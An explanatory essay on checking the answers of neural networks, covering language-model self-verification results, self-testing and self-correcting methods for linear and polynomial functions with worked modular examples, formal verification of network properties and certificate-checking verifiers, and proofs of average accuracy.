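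Such a weak check does harm because its approval is weaker evidence than the votes it overrides. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, an answer with two of the four votes was right 51.1% of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7%. The odds of being right are therefore 9.7 times as high for the answer with two votes. Choosing the one-vote answer on the checker's approval is justified only if the checker is more than 9.7 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. The small models checking themselves were 1.6 times as likely to do so, and the separate checker was 47.5 times as likely.

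That checker was larger, came from a different family and had more training in reasoning, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Agrawal and colleagues also didn't measure how well the checker would have solved the original problems itself.

The best evidence for self-checking comes from models trained to do it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first saw that their model had the familiar tendency to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had trained that verifier on proofs scored by mathematicians, and used another model to judge whether the flaws the verifier reported were real. They then rewarded the proof-writing model both for writing good proofs and for assessing its own work accurately, with the self-assessment counting for 24% of the reward.

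In the final tests, a single model wrote, criticized and revised the proofs for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed 64 of its own reviews. Mathematicians judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Other work has also had success with self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to check their own answers became about as accurate as models trained to solve problems, and sometimes more accurate. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, a system based on Google's Gemini Deep Think that writes, checks and revises proofs and has moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics.

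These results rule out the strongest version of the argument, that language models can't check themselves at all. They fit the exception that Kambhampati and colleagues allowed for training on corrections. They show that self-checking can make a model right more often, but not that the checking is sound. A false proof may pass all 64 reviews, because a model that misses a mistake once tends to miss it again. Self-Proving models avoid this problem because a separate checker, written by people, examines their proofs.

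### Correcting a function that is right on most inputs

For functions with a suitable structure, a program that is right on most inputs can give a reliable answer for every input. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994) developed the method in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*.

Suppose the numbers from 0 to 100 wrap around, as hours do on a clock, so that 101 becomes 0. Let f(x) = 3x, so that f(50) = 150 − 101 = 49. This function is linear, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). If a network computes f correctly for every input except 50, where it returns 12, it is wrong on one input in 101, or about 1%.

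Someone who needs f(50) can pick a random number r and compute f(50 + r) − f(r) instead. With r = 20, this gives

f(70) − f(20) = 8 − 60 = −52

which wraps around to 49, the right answer. The method fails only for r = 0 and r = 50, because only these choices use the network's output for 50. That is 2 of the 101 possible choices.

The same reasoning works for any linear function on numbers that wrap around. Whatever x is, both r and x + r are equally likely to be any number. If the network is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two calls is wrong 1% of the time, so the difference is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this eleven times with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake much less likely, since at least six trials would have to fail. At a failure rate of 2%, the probability is

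462 · 0.02⁶ · 0.98⁵ + … ≈ 0.000000027

or about 3 in 100 million. This limit applies to every input, including 50, because the probability is over the random choices of r rather than over inputs.

The argument assumes that the network is wrong on few inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to test this without knowing any right answers. The tester picks random pairs x and y and checks whether the network's outputs satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). A network that nearly always passes must agree with some linear function on most inputs. That function may be the wrong one, since a network that always returns 0 passes every time. A second test therefore checks whether f(z + 1) = f(z) + 3 for random z.

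For multiplying numbers that wrap around, Warmbrand reports that about 9,600 trials of the first test and 270 of the second are enough to reject, with 99.9% probability, a program that is wrong on at least a sixteenth of inputs. A program wrong on at most one input in 864 passes with the same probability. Correcting one answer then takes about 83 rounds.

Polynomials modulo a prime have a similar structure, and *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) cites a method that uses it. Along a random line through x, a polynomial of degree d becomes a polynomial in one variable of degree at most d, so its values at d + 1 other points on the line determine its value at x. With degree 20 and an error rate of 1%, the 21 calls produce a wrong result at most 21% of the time, which is low enough for a majority vote over several random lines.

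For 40 years, experts had to find such formulas by hand, until Erata and colleagues wrote a program that searches for them. It found formulas for 43 of 80 functions, and for 64 when language models suggested which inputs to combine. One formula computes the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) from σ(x + r) and σ(r). But no way of choosing a random real number makes all real numbers equally likely, so the 2% argument doesn't apply unchanged.

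*Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* notes that if a function of this kind is intractable in the worst case, it is also intractable on average. This is because a program that was fast and right on most inputs could be used to compute the function quickly on every input.

### How far this works for integration

Integration is linear too, so for any function g

∫f = ∫(f + g) − ∫g

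A program could choose a random formula G, differentiate it to get g, and ask the network to integrate f + g. Subtracting G from the result would give an antiderivative of f. The program already knows G is an integral of g, so only the integral of f + g depends on the network.

The method is hard to apply to formulas because of the randomness it needs. UC Riverside's *SelfTestingCorrecting* states the condition that adding a random element to any fixed element must give a random element. Numbers that wrap around meet this condition, since x + r is random whatever x is. Formulas don't, because 17cos(83x) + g still contains 17cos(83x) unless g happens to cancel it, and the network may fail on it for the same reason as before. The sum is also longer, and the 2019 network failed on 15% of sums of two problems that it could solve separately. Its average error rate on random formulas therefore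 gives no limit on its error rate for f + g.

The condition holds for some narrow families, such as polynomials of degree at most 20 whose coefficients are integers modulo 101. Adding a random polynomial from this family to any other makes every result equally likely, so a network that was wrong on 1% of them could be corrected by the method above. Ordinary integer coefficients nearly meet the condition if the random ones are drawn from a much larger range. If f has coefficients between −100 and 100, and g has random ones between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, the network's error rate on f + g differs from its error rate on g by at most about 0.1 percentage points. But the network then has to handle coefficients of up to about a million, far larger than nearly all the numbers in the 2019 training data. Integrating these polynomials doesn't require a network anyway, since a simple program can do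 it with at most 21 divisions.

For other formulas, adding a random g could still produce new candidates when a beam search finds none. Differentiating a candidate checks it directly, so no majority vote would be necessary.

### Proving properties of the network itself

A different approach is to analyse the network's parameters and prove something about all its outputs for a whole region of inputs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses a tiny network that computes max(0, 2x + 1). If x is between 1 and 1.1, interval arithmetic shows that 2x + 1 is between 3 and 3.2. Taking the maximum with 0 changes nothing, so the output is between 3 and 3.2 for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

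This proves a kind of robustness, the property researchers have studied most. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) defines a network f as robust around an input a if f(x) is within δ of f(a) for every x within ε of a. In the example, this holds for a = 1.05, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. For a network that recognizes images, it could mean that tiny changes to the pixels don't make the network classify a person as a cupboard. Other provable properties concern safety, such as a rule that a collision-avoidance network must turn an aircraft right when another approaches from the left.

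Interval arithmetic can give bounds too loose to prove a true statement, as with x(1 − x) earlier. Complete methods avoid this by translating the network and the property into constraints and searching for a violation, but they can take much longer.

Albarghouthi considers it unrealistic to prove that a network does its whole job correctly, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a cat. That objection doesn't apply to integration, where F′ = f is an exact definition. But the definition is hard to turn into a property that these methods can handle:

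- The inputs are formulas, and similar formulas need different answers. A network that gave the same answer for cos(83x) and cos(84x) would be robust and wrong.
- The network writes its answer one symbol at a time, and each symbol affects the next. A proof would have to follow every possible sequence.
- Whether the answer is right depends on differentiating the finished formula and testing equality, which no program can always do. The usual methods prove inequalities between numbers.

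Numerical tasks fit much better. One could try to prove, for instance, that a network's output stays within 0.01 of sin(x) for every x from 0 to 1. For a small enough family of formulas, it is simpler to test every member. There are 10,000 functions k₁cos(k₂x) with whole-number coefficients from 1 to 100, so a program could give the network all of them and check each answer by differentiating it. If every answer passed, and the network always gave the same answer to the same problem, that would prove it right on the whole family, but not on functions outside it, such as those with k₂ = 101.

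Komendantskaya also separates properties of the network from properties of the program around it. A network works on lists of numbers, so other code has to translate the problem into numbers and translate the output back. A proof about the network helps the user only if further proofs cover that code.

The software that analyses the network can also be wrong. Komendantskaya notes that even complete verifiers have bugs and rounding errors, which an attacker could exploit. Proving a large verifier correct is close to infeasible, so researchers have made one called Marabou produce certificates. When Marabou concludes that no input violates a property, it has to show that certain sets of inequalities have no solution. For example, x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 can't all be true, because adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 2. Whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, a short calculation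 like this can prove it. The first program to check Marabou's certificates had not itself been proved correct, but a later one, which uses exact arithmetic, has been.

The mathematical rules behind a verifier can also be unsound, so a computed range may leave out some of the network's possible outputs. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that finds such mistakes or proves there are none, for networks of any design. Its proofs cover the rules as written in a special language, not the large software libraries that normally carry them out.

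### Proofs of average accuracy

A model's trainer can also prove that the model is accurate on average. Amit and colleagues contrast their Self-Proving models with a 2021 method by Goldwasser and others, in which the trainer proves to a checker that the model is "probably approximately correct". This standard term means that, with high probability over the random examples used, the model's error rate is below a chosen limit.

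Such a proof could help a buyer who doesn't trust a company's published test scores. If the buyer's checker accepts it, the buyer can rely on an accuracy figure such as 99% for problems from the agreed source, but still can't tell whether a particular answer is among the other 1%. This hardly matters for a function like 3x on numbers that wrap around, because eleven random trials turn the average into a guarantee for every input. To check the integral of an arbitrary formula, the buyer still has to differentiate the answer.
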